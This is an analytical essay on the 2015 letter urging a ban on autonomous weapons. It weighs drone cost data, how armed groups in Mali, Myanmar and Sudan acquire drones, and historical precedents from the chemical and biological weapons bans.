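An FPV drone in Ukraine cost about $400 in 2025, according to Defence Blog's *What Ukraine's drones really cost*. In April 2026 the Ukrainian maker BlueBird Tech was selling one of its larger models for about $360, its co-founder Valerii Zarubin told Koval for *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* (2026). The average Kalashnikov in Killicoat's data cost $471, so piloted attack drones are already about as cheap as the rifle, although each drone works only once.

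These prices understate the cost of using drones. Tollast noted that they often leave out labour, the pilot's equipment and the explosive. Many drones also miss. If 30 per cent of flights succeed, which Tollast reports as typical, a $400 drone costs more than $1,300 per hit.

American drones cost far more. In its second batch, the Pentagon pays a fixed $3,500 for a close-quarters drone and $4,500 for a long-range one, plus $3,250 for each munition, so an armed drone costs $6,750 or $7,750. The drone price must also cover spare parts, training and a set of ground equipment for every 20 drones. Officials call the new drones "cheaper, more capable" than the first batch, but they are cheaper partly because the Pentagon set the price in advance.

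The Ukrainian drones that may find their own targets are the most expensive. LB.ua's sources put the FP-2 at $43,000 to $45,000. That price reflects its size more than its software, since it has a six-metre wingspan and can carry up to 200 kilograms. Even so, the weapon that best fits the letter's definition costs about a hundred times as much as the one nearest the price the letter predicted.

### What the money pays for

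Whether a ban would keep autonomous weapons expensive depends on who else buys the parts. A dual-use part is a component or program made for civilian buyers that also works in a weapon. The main costs of a small attack drone are the airframe and motors, the computing and cameras, the software, and the warhead.

A drone's airframe and motors come mostly from civilian industry. Ukrainian firms make 85 per cent of their frames in Ukraine but at most 25 per cent of their motors, according to the military news site Militarnyi. The motors need strong permanent magnets, and China dominates magnet production. Drones use the same kind of battery cells as electric vehicles. Tollast found that Ukraine's heavier drones used motors from farm drones, which China's largest drone maker, DJI, sells in the hundreds of thousands.

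Much of the computing and most of the cameras also began as consumer goods. In 2022 the Russian arms company Almaz-Antey announced an FPV drone that observers widely took to be a Chinese racing model with added waterproofing. Thermal cameras are a partial exception, because they were too expensive to put on a disposable drone until Russia and Ukraine began competing for them in late 2023. Makers can buy small commercial computers for target recognition, like the one in the Lancet.

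Unlike with hardware, almost all of the cost of software lies in writing the first copy. If a targeting program costs $10 million to develop, it adds $10,000 to the cost of each weapon when 1,000 are built, and $10 when a million are built. Some of the development is already done for civilian purposes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe face recognition and navigation as inherently dual-use techniques. A military buyer may still have to pay to collect images of military targets and test the program in combat.

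The warhead is the only part with no civilian market. In the Pentagon's price list, the munition accounts for 42 to 48 per cent of an armed drone's price. Ukrainian price lists often leave out the munition, so its share there is unclear.

This breakdown only partly supports the letter's point about raw materials. Autonomous weapons don't need anything like enriched uranium, but they need magnets, lithium and, for thermal cameras, germanium, and China can restrict all three. Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal* polled 30 Ukrainian manufacturers and found that Chinese restrictions had forced some to pay triple for certain components. The materials are cheap as long as a firm can buy from the same suppliers as everyone else.

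### The learning curve

Economists have a standard way to describe how rising production lowers costs. On a learning curve, the cost of making one more unit falls by a fixed share each time total output since the start of production doubles. Workers get faster, factories waste less, and suppliers invest in better machines. If a product costs C₀ when makers have built N₀ of it, and the cost falls by a share r per doubling, then after N units it costs:

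C = C₀ × (1 − r)^d, where d = log₂(N / N₀)

The number of doublings is d. Suppose a weapon costs $1,000 once makers have built 1,000 of them, and r is 20 per cent. Reaching 1,024,000 units takes ten doublings, and multiplying $1,000 by 0.8 ten times gives about $107. If a ban stops production at 8,000 units, there are only three doublings, and the weapon costs $512. This is the letter's argument at its strongest, since the ban leaves the weapon almost five times as expensive.

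Now suppose that $900 of the original $1,000 pays for dual-use parts, and that civilian sales make those parts cheaper at the same pace whatever armies do. Without a ban, the weapon still ends up at $107. With a ban, the dual-use parts fall to about $97 and the military parts stop getting cheaper at $51, for a total of $148. The ban now adds only $41 to the price, and few buyers would give up a weapon over that.

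| Share of the original cost that is dual-use | Price after 1,024,000 units | Price if a ban stops output at 8,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| None | $107 | $512 |
| Half | $107 | $310 |
| Nine-tenths | $107 | $148 |

The price claim therefore depends on how much of the cost only military production brings down.

The 20 per cent rate in the example is close to what the Pentagon first planned. Washington Technology's *Pentagon launches $1B program to build industrial base for U.S. attack drones* (2025) gives the schedule as 30,000 drones at $5,000 each, then 60,000 at the same price, 100,000 at $3,000 and 150,000 at $2,300. Total output would double about three and a half times while the price fell by 54 per cent, or about 20 per cent per doubling. But these are targets, and by June 2026 officials were speaking of a final price of about $3,000.

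### How large the military share is

The war in Ukraine is the best available test, since few weapons have gone from workshops to millions of units so fast. Tollast reports that Ukraine assembled around 600,000 FPV drones in 2023, and that some cost less than $500. Output in 2024 and 2025 brought the total to nearly 6 million, a little over three doublings. If the price had fallen 20 per cent with each doubling, a $500 drone would by then have cost about $240. The published prices of $360 to $400 imply that it fell by around 10 per cent per doubling at most. These prices are for different makers' models, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that military volume was driving the price down quickly.

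Zarubin's account fits this. He said BlueBird's output had grown for two years without making its drones cheaper. His firm has to pay for Chinese parts months in advance with expensive loans, and Ukrainian makers scatter production over dozens of small sites so that Russian missiles can't destroy it all at once. The war also keeps changing the product. Ihor Lutsenko, a Ukrainian serviceman, told LB.ua that hardly any manufacturer goes a year without redesigning its drone. Learning curves apply when makers repeat roughly the same task, but here some of the learning went into longer range and resistance to jamming. An army in peacetime, ordering one design from one large factory, might see prices fall faster.

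American experience shows how much the civilian supply chain is worth. US law and the programme's own rules keep many Chinese components out of the Pentagon's drones. The rules for the second batch also excluded Chinese motors and batteries, and Travis Metz, who runs the programme, admitted that the "vast majority" of drones the United States had bought earlier probably had Chinese motors, Forsal.pl reports. Tollast says some components cost up to ten times more without Chinese suppliers, and Roblin blames the shortage of permitted parts for the late deliveries. The Pentagon's drones cost about ten times as much as BlueBird's.

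Parts don't explain all of that gap. The American price includes equipment that the Ukrainian one leaves out, and Zarubin says Western arms makers make much larger profits, though he has an interest in saying so. An earlier comparison, from 2022, is between more similar drones. An American military quadcopter, the Golden Eagle, cost $14,800 with its controller, while a DJI drone with the same thermal resolution and similar flight time cost about $5,000. The American drone was tougher and had a more sensitive camera and strong encryption, but Ukrainian units bought thousands of Chinese drones and only a few hundred Golden Eagles.

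Together these comparisons suggest that civilian manufacturing made small attack drones cheap before armies ordered them by the million. That weakens the price claim but doesn't refute it, because dual-use parts can still depend on military buyers. The Ukrainian ministry's figures imply that Ukraine received 3 million FPV drones in 2025 and Russia built about 4 million. At four motors per quadcopter, the two armies would have used some 28 million small motors that year. Orders on that scale must have encouraged Chinese factories to expand, and Tollast describes a "deluge" of Chinese components reaching the market once the drone war was under way. The race may therefore be part of the reason these parts are cheap for civilian buyers too.

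Even so, a ban on autonomous weapons would leave most of that demand in place. The letter excluded remotely piloted drones, so armies could go on ordering them by the million, and their frames, motors, cameras and warheads would keep getting cheaper. An autonomous weapon can use all of those parts, and even the warheads, which are purely military, would not become scarcer. A ban would end military spending only on what makes the weapon autonomous, which is mainly the targeting software and its training and testing.

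The price claim is therefore most plausible for software. Tollast found that training is what holds back automated targeting, which suggests that the software is still difficult to develop. Once an army has paid for that work, each further copy costs almost nothing. But Russell has warned that someone need only adapt the software of commercial drones for killing. The easier that adaptation is, the less the low price depends on a military race.

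## The spread claim: how armed groups obtain such weapons

Even very cheap autonomous weapons would have to reach armed groups before they could do much of the harm that the signatories of the 2015 letter feared. The signatories thought this was only a matter of time. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has since warned that autonomous weapons could spread among armed groups and criminal organisations, according to Anews' *UN rights chief urges binding treaty on autonomous weapons before too late* (2026). Haberler's *BM İnsan Hakları Yüksek Komiseri Türk, otonom silahlara acil bağlayıcı kural istedi* (2026) reports that on 13 November 2026 he called on governments to agree urgently on binding rules.

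In passages quoted in Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*, Türk argued on legal grounds that states must protect their people's right to life and therefore have to limit the spread of potentially lethal weapons "for unauthorized use". He thought the most effective way to do this was to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wrote in 2026 that autonomous weapons "will proliferate" like any other weapon. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that mentioned proliferation to "non-State actors", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

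These are forecasts, and whether a ban could prevent the predicted outcomes depends on how armed groups would obtain the weapons. States control some supply routes much more than others.

### Five routes to an armed group

A sponsor state can give a group finished weapons, as the Soviet Union did with rifles. The sponsor has to own the weapons or be able to buy them, but it doesn't need to make millions of them, because a few hundred would be a large supply for most groups.

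A group can also buy weapons that soldiers, officials or thieves have taken from state factories and arsenals. This is the black market mentioned in the 2015 letter, and it depends heavily on mass production, because dealers can't trade regularly in weapons that armies own only in small numbers.

Armed groups can capture a weapon only if an army has it and brings it within reach. Capture would probably yield few autonomous weapons, because many designs destroy themselves when they attack, so a group would have to overrun a depot. Sometimes a group captures only part of a system, such as a drone's control station, which is of little use without the aircraft. In April 2026, rebels in Mali captured an intact control station for the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish military drone, and held it temporarily, according to *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes,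 2026).

An armed group can assemble a weapon from dual-use parts even if no state has mass-produced it, because civilian demand keeps the parts on sale. Only the warhead has to come from elsewhere, so the group must make its own explosive device or obtain a military one.

The last route is to copy the software that selects targets, which an armed group could do even if no one had mass-produced a weapon that uses it. One copy leaked from an army or its contractor would be enough, and a civilian program that the group could adapt might be too. Better security at arsenals would not prevent either. The group would still need drones that can run the software and people able to install it.

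### How many groups have drones

Evidence about these routes comes almost entirely from remotely piloted drones. Researchers came to the subject late. In an early article, Chávez and Swed (2020) argued that scholars had either neglected commercial drones or confused them with military ones. As a result, scholars had underestimated how widely armed groups used drones. Islamic State had flown hundreds of sorties against Western and Middle Eastern troops with drones costing a few hundred dollars each. *The proliferation of drones to violent nonstate actors* (Chávez and Swed, 2021) added that research on the spread of drones still focused mainly on states.

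Estimates of the number of non-state groups with drones have grown quickly. The *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024), from the UN's counter-terrorism office (UNOCT), cites a 2020 count of at least 20 groups with armed or unarmed drones and a later estimate of 65, based on Chávez and Swed's research. *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), from ACLED, which records violent events around the world, counts 469 non-state groups that had used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025.

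These figures don't form a consistent series, because different researchers used different rules to compile them. Much of the jump may come from Myanmar, which has many small resistance groups and, according to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, one of the world's highest rates of drone use by armed groups.

The number of attacks has risen less smoothly. CTC at West Point's *The Rising Threat of Non-State Actor Commercial Drone Use* cites a study that found 252 attacks by armed groups in 2017, most of them by Islamic State as it defended Mosul and Raqqa. The number fell to 35 in 2018, after it lost both cities, then went up and down before reaching 265 in 2023. The defeat of one group is now much less likely to remove most of the world's attacks. Kempkey and colleagues report that cartel drone attacks in Mexico alone rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. In Colombia, ACLED recorded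 1 attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026).

The exact numbers are unreliable. Colombia's defence ministry counted 333 drone attacks in 2025, more than twice ACLED's figure. For 2020, the study cited by CTC at West Point counted 105 attacks worldwide, while UNOCT found 65 in another database. Still, all the recent counts show an increase. The use of the drones has changed too. Officials who answered UNOCT's questions in 2022 and early 2023 reported surveillance more often than any other use. *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025) describes groups across Africa moving from gathering intelligence to attacking.

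### Where the drones come from

Nobody seems to have measured what share of armed groups' drones came from shops and what share from states. The closest evidence is the survey that UNOCT ran with Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons found in war zones. Officials from 21 countries reported how armed groups had obtained or tried to obtain drones.

| Route | Countries reporting it, out of 21 |
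|---|---|
| Commercial purchase | 14 |
| Smuggling across borders | 11 |
| Building or modifying drones | 10 |
| Supply by a sponsor state | 8 |
| Theft or loss from lawful owners, including states | 5 |
| Capture or loss from forces in the field | 4 |

Commercial purchase ranks first, and the two routes closest to leakage from arsenals rank last. But the ranking is based on how many countries have seen each route, which may differ greatly from how many drones came through it. Officials did not separate successful attempts from failed ones, and UNOCT did not check their answers. The smuggling category also overlaps with the others, because a smuggled drone may have been bought in a shop or given by a sponsor.

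Groups often combine routes. Countries reported 2.6 routes on average, and nine of the ten that had seen groups build drones had also seen them use another route, most often buying parts. At a meeting held alongside the survey, a state with long experience of drone attacks described a recent drone with wooden parts and a lawnmower engine. The state's officials had not seen a factory-made drone for two or three years.

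Know-how can spread through ties between armed groups. A third of the countries had seen such groups help one another acquire drones. UNOCT also quotes a later statistical study by Chávez and Swed, in which the best predictor of whether a group adopted drones was ties to another group that already used them. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, are now working with al-Shabaab and Islamic State's branch in Somalia on their drones, according to ADF Magazine. The Houthis have relied partly on smuggled components. Yemen's government told UNOCT that it had seized 548 propellers in one shipment in 2022 and 100 engines in another in 2023.

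### Mali, Myanmar and Sudan

Lyammouri and Milnes studied 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in seven African countries between September 2023 and July 2026. In the earliest, JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, dropped home-made bombs on a militia camp in Mali. By March 2026 the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg rebel group in northern Mali, was able to send about 25 drones against an army camp at Gao airport.

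The FLA relied largely on civilian drones. In 2025 it converted a Chinese surveillance drone for attacks and flew an FPV drone with an anti-tank warhead against a Russian convoy. The FPV drone would have cost several hundred dollars on the open market. The warhead was a military product of a kind widely available in the region. Most such warheads presumably leaked from state stocks or came from sponsors at some point, so even this improvised weapon probably depended on a state for its most dangerous part.

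Lyammouri and Milnes think these groups lack drones more than they lack skill. The FLA's own footage of the April 2026 offensive on Kidal shows only four drone strikes. The groups have tried every advanced tactic but can't use any of them often, because that would take an industry or a state sponsor, and they have neither. This conclusion is an informed estimate from a model that adapts Ukrainian figures on training and losses to conditions in the Sahel. If it is right, large-scale production by states, followed by leakage to these groups, would remove the main limit on what they can do.

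In Myanmar, resistance groups have also armed themselves with drones mostly without a state's help. After the 2021 coup they had no jets or helicopters, and ACLED describes modified commercial drones as their entire "air force". They made their own bombs for the drones and depended on help from older ethnic armies, many of which run weapons factories. Richard Horsey of the International Crisis Group told War on the Rocks that the groups had also built fixed-wing drones by hand, and that drones gave them an edge against the army's fortified bases.

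According to ACLED in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026), Sudan's army gets its drone technology from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt, and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group fighting it, gets drones through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates deny arming the RSF. Drone attacks by all parties killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025, a 600 per cent increase on the year before.

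The RSF comes close to the warlord bent on ethnic cleansing whom the signatories described. Its ethnically motivated violence in Darfur has revived accusations of genocide. ACLED recorded more than 4,200 civilians killed in RSF attacks, with weapons of all kinds, in the first 11 months of 2025, more than in attacks by any other non-state group. If ACLED is right about the supply networks, the group that best fits the signatories' description gets its drones with the help of a state.

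### Whether any group has used an autonomous weapon

There is no confirmed case of an armed group using an autonomous weapon. In August, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that, according to experts, nobody had yet confirmed the use of a fully autonomous weapon to target people directly. The Straits Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reported that no army is known to have used such a weapon against people. Both statements cover armies as well as armed groups.

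Neither statement rules out a drone that picked out an empty vehicle by itself. Anews also notes that public information does not always establish how far a person was involved in a particular attack. An outsider usually can't tell from a video of the impact whether the drone chose its target or a pilot steered it.

The reported attacks that sound most autonomous involved human pilots. News reports called the FLA's attack at Gao a swarm, but 18 people flew the 25 drones. Lyammouri and Milnes point out that it would not count as a swarm under NATO's definition, which requires the aircraft to be autonomous and to communicate in flight. The FLA has also released footage in which operators adjust a lock on a target and strike it again as it moves for cover. If the lock is pixel locking, as on many Ukrainian drones, these are still not autonomous weapons. Kempkey and colleagues studied what passes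 from one conflict zone to another and concluded that armed groups had so far acquired human skill rather than AI knowledge.

Armed groups may not have needed autonomy yet. Defenders used anti-drone equipment in only ten of the 245 cases in Africa, so piloted drones usually got through. Where an army does jam radio signals, a pilot can control the drone over a fibre-optic cable that trails behind it, and the FLA has reportedly had such drones since July 2025. This weakens one of the main reasons for an armed group to want a weapon that finds its own targets.

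The remaining reason for an armed group to want autonomous weapons is a shortage of people. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the attack at Gao took about 8,600 hours of training, roughly 180 practice drones and a wider team of about 54 people. An autonomous weapon would remove much of that burden, although the group would still need the drones. Officials told UNOCT that they were worried about AI giving drones more autonomy in flight and targeting, but they described this as an emerging danger.

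### Whether states would be the main source

Armed groups get ordinary attack drones less often through the black market in state weapons than by buying civilian drones and adapting them. Few countries in the UN survey had seen groups steal or capture drones. If autonomous weapons followed the same pattern, groups would get them about as soon as suitable software was available to civilians, whether or not armies had mass-produced such weapons. Prohibition would then achieve much less than Türk's office hopes. The office warned that armed groups could get these weapons increasingly easily unless governments prohibit them.

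A defender of the letter could reply that armed groups can build such weapons themselves only in small numbers. That limit matters little for an assassination, but killing members of an ethnic group across a city or region would take more weapons than most groups could build, and the FLA's experience suggests that even a few dozen drones are hard to maintain. For killing on that scale, states would probably be the main source. Judging by Sudan, they would supply the weapons deliberately more often than lose them through carelessness, so the danger would depend on the choices of a few governments, as it did with the Kalashnikov.

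Software makes the distinction between home-built and state-supplied weapons less clear. A sponsor could give a group a tested targeting program, which the group could use to turn its own commercial drones into autonomous weapons. The group could also get the program through a leak, and could then pass it on to its allies. An arms race would make this more likely because states would fund better programs, even if none of them mass-produced the weapons.

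How much a state's help matters to an armed group depends on how far military programs are ahead of the civilian ones the group could adapt by itself. Tollast found that training the software still holds back automated targeting even in Ukraine, which suggests that a group working alone would struggle. Help from a state would probably make a large difference for now, but the advantage will shrink as civilian software improves.

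## The objection that a ban binds only those who obey it

Many critics of the 2015 letter share the signatories' fear of armed groups with autonomous weapons but oppose a ban. They think a treaty would take the weapons away from governments that keep their word, while terrorists, warlords and dishonest governments went on acquiring them. Sam Wallace, a former US army officer, called the proposed ban "unrealistic and dangerous". Tegmark (2015) quoted him in *Wallace defends AI weapons* when announcing a joint reply with Russell and Walsh.

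The objection contains several claims that should be judged separately, because a ban could be unrealistic without being dangerous. Critics say that armed groups do not sign treaties, and that no ban on simple autonomous weapons can last because anyone can build one in a basement. They also say that states that obeyed a ban could not defend themselves against everyone else.

### Armed groups do not sign treaties

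Some armed groups have pledged not to use landmines, but a group that sets out to kill civilians has little reason to make such a promise. A 2017 article in The Cipher Brief argued that "terrorists and rogue regimes" would use automation in weapons whatever law-abiding nations decided. *Democratizing harm*, a 2021 Brookings report by the political scientist Sarah Kreps on how non-state groups use AI, judges outright bans on AI, or on the autonomous vehicles that rely on it, unlikely to be effective or feasible. Kreps is a little more hopeful about shared norms. She accepts that norms may not prevent misuse by non-state groups, but expects them to hinder states from exporting harmful AI technology to those groups.

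The usual reply is that although a treaty binds only states, it can require each state to bind everyone on its territory. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which was signed in 1993 and took effect in 1997, requires each member to pass criminal laws that forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the Convention forbids the state to do. Those laws must also cover the member's citizens abroad.

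Japan, for example, applies the Chemical Weapons Convention to individuals through its *Act on Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and Control of Specific Chemicals* (1995). Article 3 bans anyone from making, possessing, transferring or accepting a chemical weapon, or holding the ingredients in order to make one. Companies need a licence to make or use the listed chemicals, must keep them under lock and must tell the police if any go missing. A person can therefore go to prison for breaking the Convention's rules, even without having heard of it.

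In 2004 the UN Security Council extended this approach in resolution 1540, which binds every UN member, including those outside the treaties. States may not support any non-state actor that tries to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This ban on support applies to sponsor states, the most likely source of autonomous weapons for large-scale killing. States must also pass and enforce laws against such attempts, and control their borders and exports. But the resolution covers drones only if they are specially designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It does not cover a drone that finds its own victims and carries an ordinary explosive, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would need similar provisions.

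These provisions answer the claim that a treaty cannot reach people who never signed it. They don't help much where a government has lost control of territory, as in northern Mali, because nobody there can arrest the offenders. In such places the treaty's effect would depend on the states that might supply the offenders.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The letter's signatories cited the chemical and biological weapons bans as successes. Human Rights Watch has also cited earlier disarmament treaties to argue that a ban on autonomous weapons is achievable and would be effective. Two armed groups have severely tested the chemical weapons ban.

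Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect that wanted to overthrow the government and rule in its place. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (1999) describes three indiscriminate releases of the nerve agent sarin within about a year. In March 1994 the sect tried to kill the leader of a rival sect but harmed its own members instead. In June it attacked the town of Matsumoto, aiming at three judges who were expected to rule against it in a land dispute. The judges survived, but the attack killed 8 people and injured 140, according to the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*.

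On 20 March 1995 the sect released sarin on the Tokyo subway during the morning rush hour. The agency counts 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured. A 14th victim died in 2020, according to iNFOnews' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* (2025). Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026) gives the toll as 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured.

The chemical weapons ban can explain very little of what limited Aum, because it hardly applied in Japan. The Convention was still two years from taking effect at the time of the subway attack. According to a 1995 chronology hosted by Religio, investigators found chemical traces of sarin at Aum's compound but made no arrests over them, because Japanese law did not forbid making or possessing it. The chronology is weak evidence on a point of law, but the dates of the legislation are consistent with it. Japan promulgated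 its chemical weapons act on 5 April 1995, sixteen days after the attack, and later that year added the *Act on Prevention of Bodily Harm by Sarin and Similar Substances* (1995).

An earlier law might have saved lives. The Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan says that police traced purchases of sarin ingredients to one of Aum's front companies within a month of the Matsumoto attack. In October 1994 a detective disguised as a hiker collected soil near the sect's buildings, and on New Year's Day a national newspaper reported that sarin residue had been found there. If making sarin had been a crime in itself, the police would have had grounds to act on this evidence without first proving who had attacked Matsumoto. But Yuji Nakamura, a lawyer for the victims, blames a botched investigation that failed to link the sect to its earlier crimes, and a new law would not have fixed that. The sect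 was also watching the police. According to Japan's Ministry of Justice, the sect's leader ordered the subway attack to prevent a raid that he thought was coming.

Zanders attributed the sect's limits mainly to difficulty and secrecy. A state can hire a foreign specialist for a few months to solve a problem, but Aum had to recruit specialists and convince them of its cause, because an outsider might have talked. It also spread its money over too many projects, including a laser gun, an earthquake machine and a nuclear device. Zanders thought that few other terrorist groups would ever have comparable resources, and that with more focus Aum would probably have solved many of its technical problems.

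One of those projects was a production line for Kalashnikovs. Aum had many followers in Russia, where it could have bought the rifles on the black market, but its leaders preferred to make their own. The court cases that Kito summarises include an attempt to make about 1,000 rifles between June 1994 and March 1995, but the sect finished only one. This is good evidence for the signatories' view that a black market matters, since a rich and determined group got almost nothing from trying to build a weapon that factories were making by the million.

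Aum also failed with biological weapons. Sugishima notes that its members could not overcome the technical difficulties, and that prosecutors never charged them for the attempts. Japan had joined the biological weapons ban long before, yet the attempts revealed several gaps in its law. Bleek writes in *CNS Issue Brief* that the sect's programme was the most extensive by any non-state group discovered so far, and that repeated failure did not discourage its members. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the sect, thought chemical weapons were easier for terrorists than biological ones. He explained in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes a practical feel gained from laboratory work.

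Autonomous weapons may be easier to make than nerve agent. Nerve agent is dangerous to make, and success with a small batch does not guarantee success with a large one. Installing a targeting program carries no risk of poisoning, and every copy of the program works equally well. Once suitable software is easy to get, the difficulty that held Aum back may therefore protect people much less from home-made autonomous weapons.

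### The Islamic State's chemical attacks

Iraq and Syria had both joined the Convention before the Islamic State used chemical weapons there. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Islamic State Chemical Weapons* says the group carried out possibly 37 chemical attacks from 2014 on, but warns that many reports are unreliable. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported a count of at least 52 by the analysis company IHS.

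The attacks killed few people. The Combating Terrorism Center article gives a handful of confirmed deaths, and it found reasonable evidence that sulphur mustard, the only military agent the group made, killed one person and injured 39. The Arms Control Association's *Islamic State Group Blamed for Chemical Attack in Syria* reports that in February 2024 the Convention's inspectors held the group responsible for a September 2015 attack on the town of Marea, in which 11 people showed symptoms. The finding came more than eight years after the attack, too late to deter the group's attacks in that war.

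Some analysts suspected that the mustard came from stocks left over from Saddam Hussein's rule, which would have been a case of leakage, but samples from an earlier attack at Marea indicated that the group had made its own. According to the researchers, only Aum had previously produced such agents in any useful quantity. The bans may be part of the reason that only two groups have done so in several decades, because they close off the legal market and give police a reason to watch suspicious purchases. But the difficulty of making the agents would also explain the low number, and these cases don't show how much each contributed.

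Military defeat did more than law to end the Islamic State's chemical weapons production. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* (2017) concludes that the group apparently had to stop production after losing the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2017, although American intelligence believed it had set up a new cell elsewhere.

The group's leaders also seem to have had doubts. They advertised their armed drones, but researchers who read over 80 issues of their magazines found no mention of chemical weapons in those published within about a week of 16 chemical attacks. The leaders may have thought the weapons ineffective, or they may have feared moral outrage among their own supporters. Al-Qaeda's Syrian affiliate al-Nusra, another jihadist group in the same war, did not use chemical weapons at all, which shows that groups can choose restraint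 for their own reasons even when no treaty binds them. Chapman (2017), in *Islamic State and Al-Nusra*, compared the two groups because they were otherwise so similar, and attributed the difference partly to al-Qaeda and the Islamic State having long followed different strategies.

Most of the Islamic State's well-documented chemical attacks involved chlorine. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids anyone to use chlorine as a weapon, but no government can take it off the market, because cities need it to clean their drinking water. The Islamic State's predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, carried out about 20 chlorine attacks in 2006 and 2007. That campaign may have ended because Iraq's government suspended chlorine shipments. A cholera epidemic broke out in 2007, and a shortage of chlorine for water treatment may have contributed to it.

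In this respect an autonomous drone resembles chlorine more than sarin, because its motors, cameras and small computers have millions of legitimate buyers. Governments can license the few chemicals needed to make a nerve agent because ordinary customers rarely need them. The licensing that supports the chemical weapons ban would be far harder to apply to drone parts, although governments already control the explosives that a home-made drone would have to carry.

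### Weapons from a basement

Simpson's 2015 reply to the letter centred on this objection. He thought a ban was perhaps plausible for expensive, advanced autonomous weapons, because few countries can make them and outsiders can see those countries' industries and test programmes. But he called it "deeply implausible" that a ban would hold for technology "you can build in your basement". The philosopher Patrick Lin told Gizmodo, in *Why the argument against a ban on autonomous killer robots*, that he sympathised with a ban but could hardly imagine how it would work, since any AI research could be used for war.

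Russell (2015), in *What if*, replied that the same complaints about the difficulty of checking compliance and the existence of dual-use technology could be made about chemical weapons, biological weapons and blinding lasers, which treaties already ban. Those treaties had largely stopped arms races and removed the industrial capacity to make the weapons in bulk, while civilian chemistry and biology carried on. Walsh made a similar reply in *The Conversation* to the philosopher Jai Galliott, who had called UN bans virtually useless. China and the United States had both developed blinding lasers before a UN ban took effect in 1998, but Walsh noted that nobody was using them on any battlefield.

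This reply refutes the claim that dual-use technology makes every ban futile, but it gives less support to a ban on autonomous weapons in particular. The Cipher Brief article names a weapon's availability, dangers and military benefits as factors in whether a ban succeeds, and treats a clear line between permitted and forbidden weapons as a precondition. Autonomous drones do badly on most of these counts. Their parts are widely available and armies expect a great deal from them, whereas blinding lasers were never as easy to obtain or as useful to an army. The line between permitted and forbidden drones also depends on whether a person or a machine chose the target.

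The objection also depends on what Simpson meant by a ban that sticks. If one successful violation discredits a ban, then Aum and the Islamic State discredited the ban on chemical weapons, yet few people would repeal it for that reason. A ban on autonomous weapons need not stop everyone either. In February 2026, A Philosopher's Blog opposed the letter and argued that "enterprising terrorists and warlords can build their own" robotic weapons, for instance from self-driving cars. But it conceded that they might have a harder time without cheap weapons to buy, and that a ban could then be worthwhile because it would reduce deaths and oppression.

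### States that cheat

A state committed the worst known violation of either ban. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and was one of its three depositary governments, but then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin did not admit that the programme had existed until 1992. The convention had no inspectors who could have found it sooner.

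States have also violated bans on chemical weapons. Saddam Hussein's forces gassed Iranian soldiers and Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s, although Iraq had accepted an older treaty against using chemical weapons in war. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international investigators later found that its government had continued to use chlorine and sarin. Walsh conceded that states had breached the chemical ban, but argued that stigma had still limited the weapons' use.

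The Soviet case is a warning because the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for years, even though such a programme needs laboratories, staff and test sites. A government that wanted to evade a ban on autonomous weapons could openly build remotely piloted drones and keep in reserve the software that lets them choose targets, and inspectors counting drones in the factory would see nothing illegal.

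Even so, nobody has found an armed group with a Soviet biological weapon, the kind of spread that the letter's signatories feared from autonomous weapons. A state that has to deny owning a weapon can't easily hand it out as Moscow handed out the Kalashnikov. A ban that a major power secretly broke could therefore still limit the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups, at least until the cheating became open.

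### Whether obedient states could defend themselves

Simpson asked readers to imagine the officials who had to arm the American infantry after the Second World War. Knowing that simple, effective rifles were coming, they would have been wrong not to develop one, and he thought governments were in the same position with autonomous weapons. Hundreds of small machines might one day attack together, and "defending against swarms will require your own swarm." The Cipher Brief article also warned that a ban could backfire if it kept law-abiding countries from using automation to protect themselves.

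Simpson objected to a ban that the West would impose on itself, but allowed that a ban which also bound its enemies might be justified. The letter's defenders answer that they never asked for one-sided restraint. Walsh described the proposal as "an arms control agreement", under which rivals would give up the weapons too. Russell did cite an example of one-sided restraint, Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, but he saw it as an act of self-defence.

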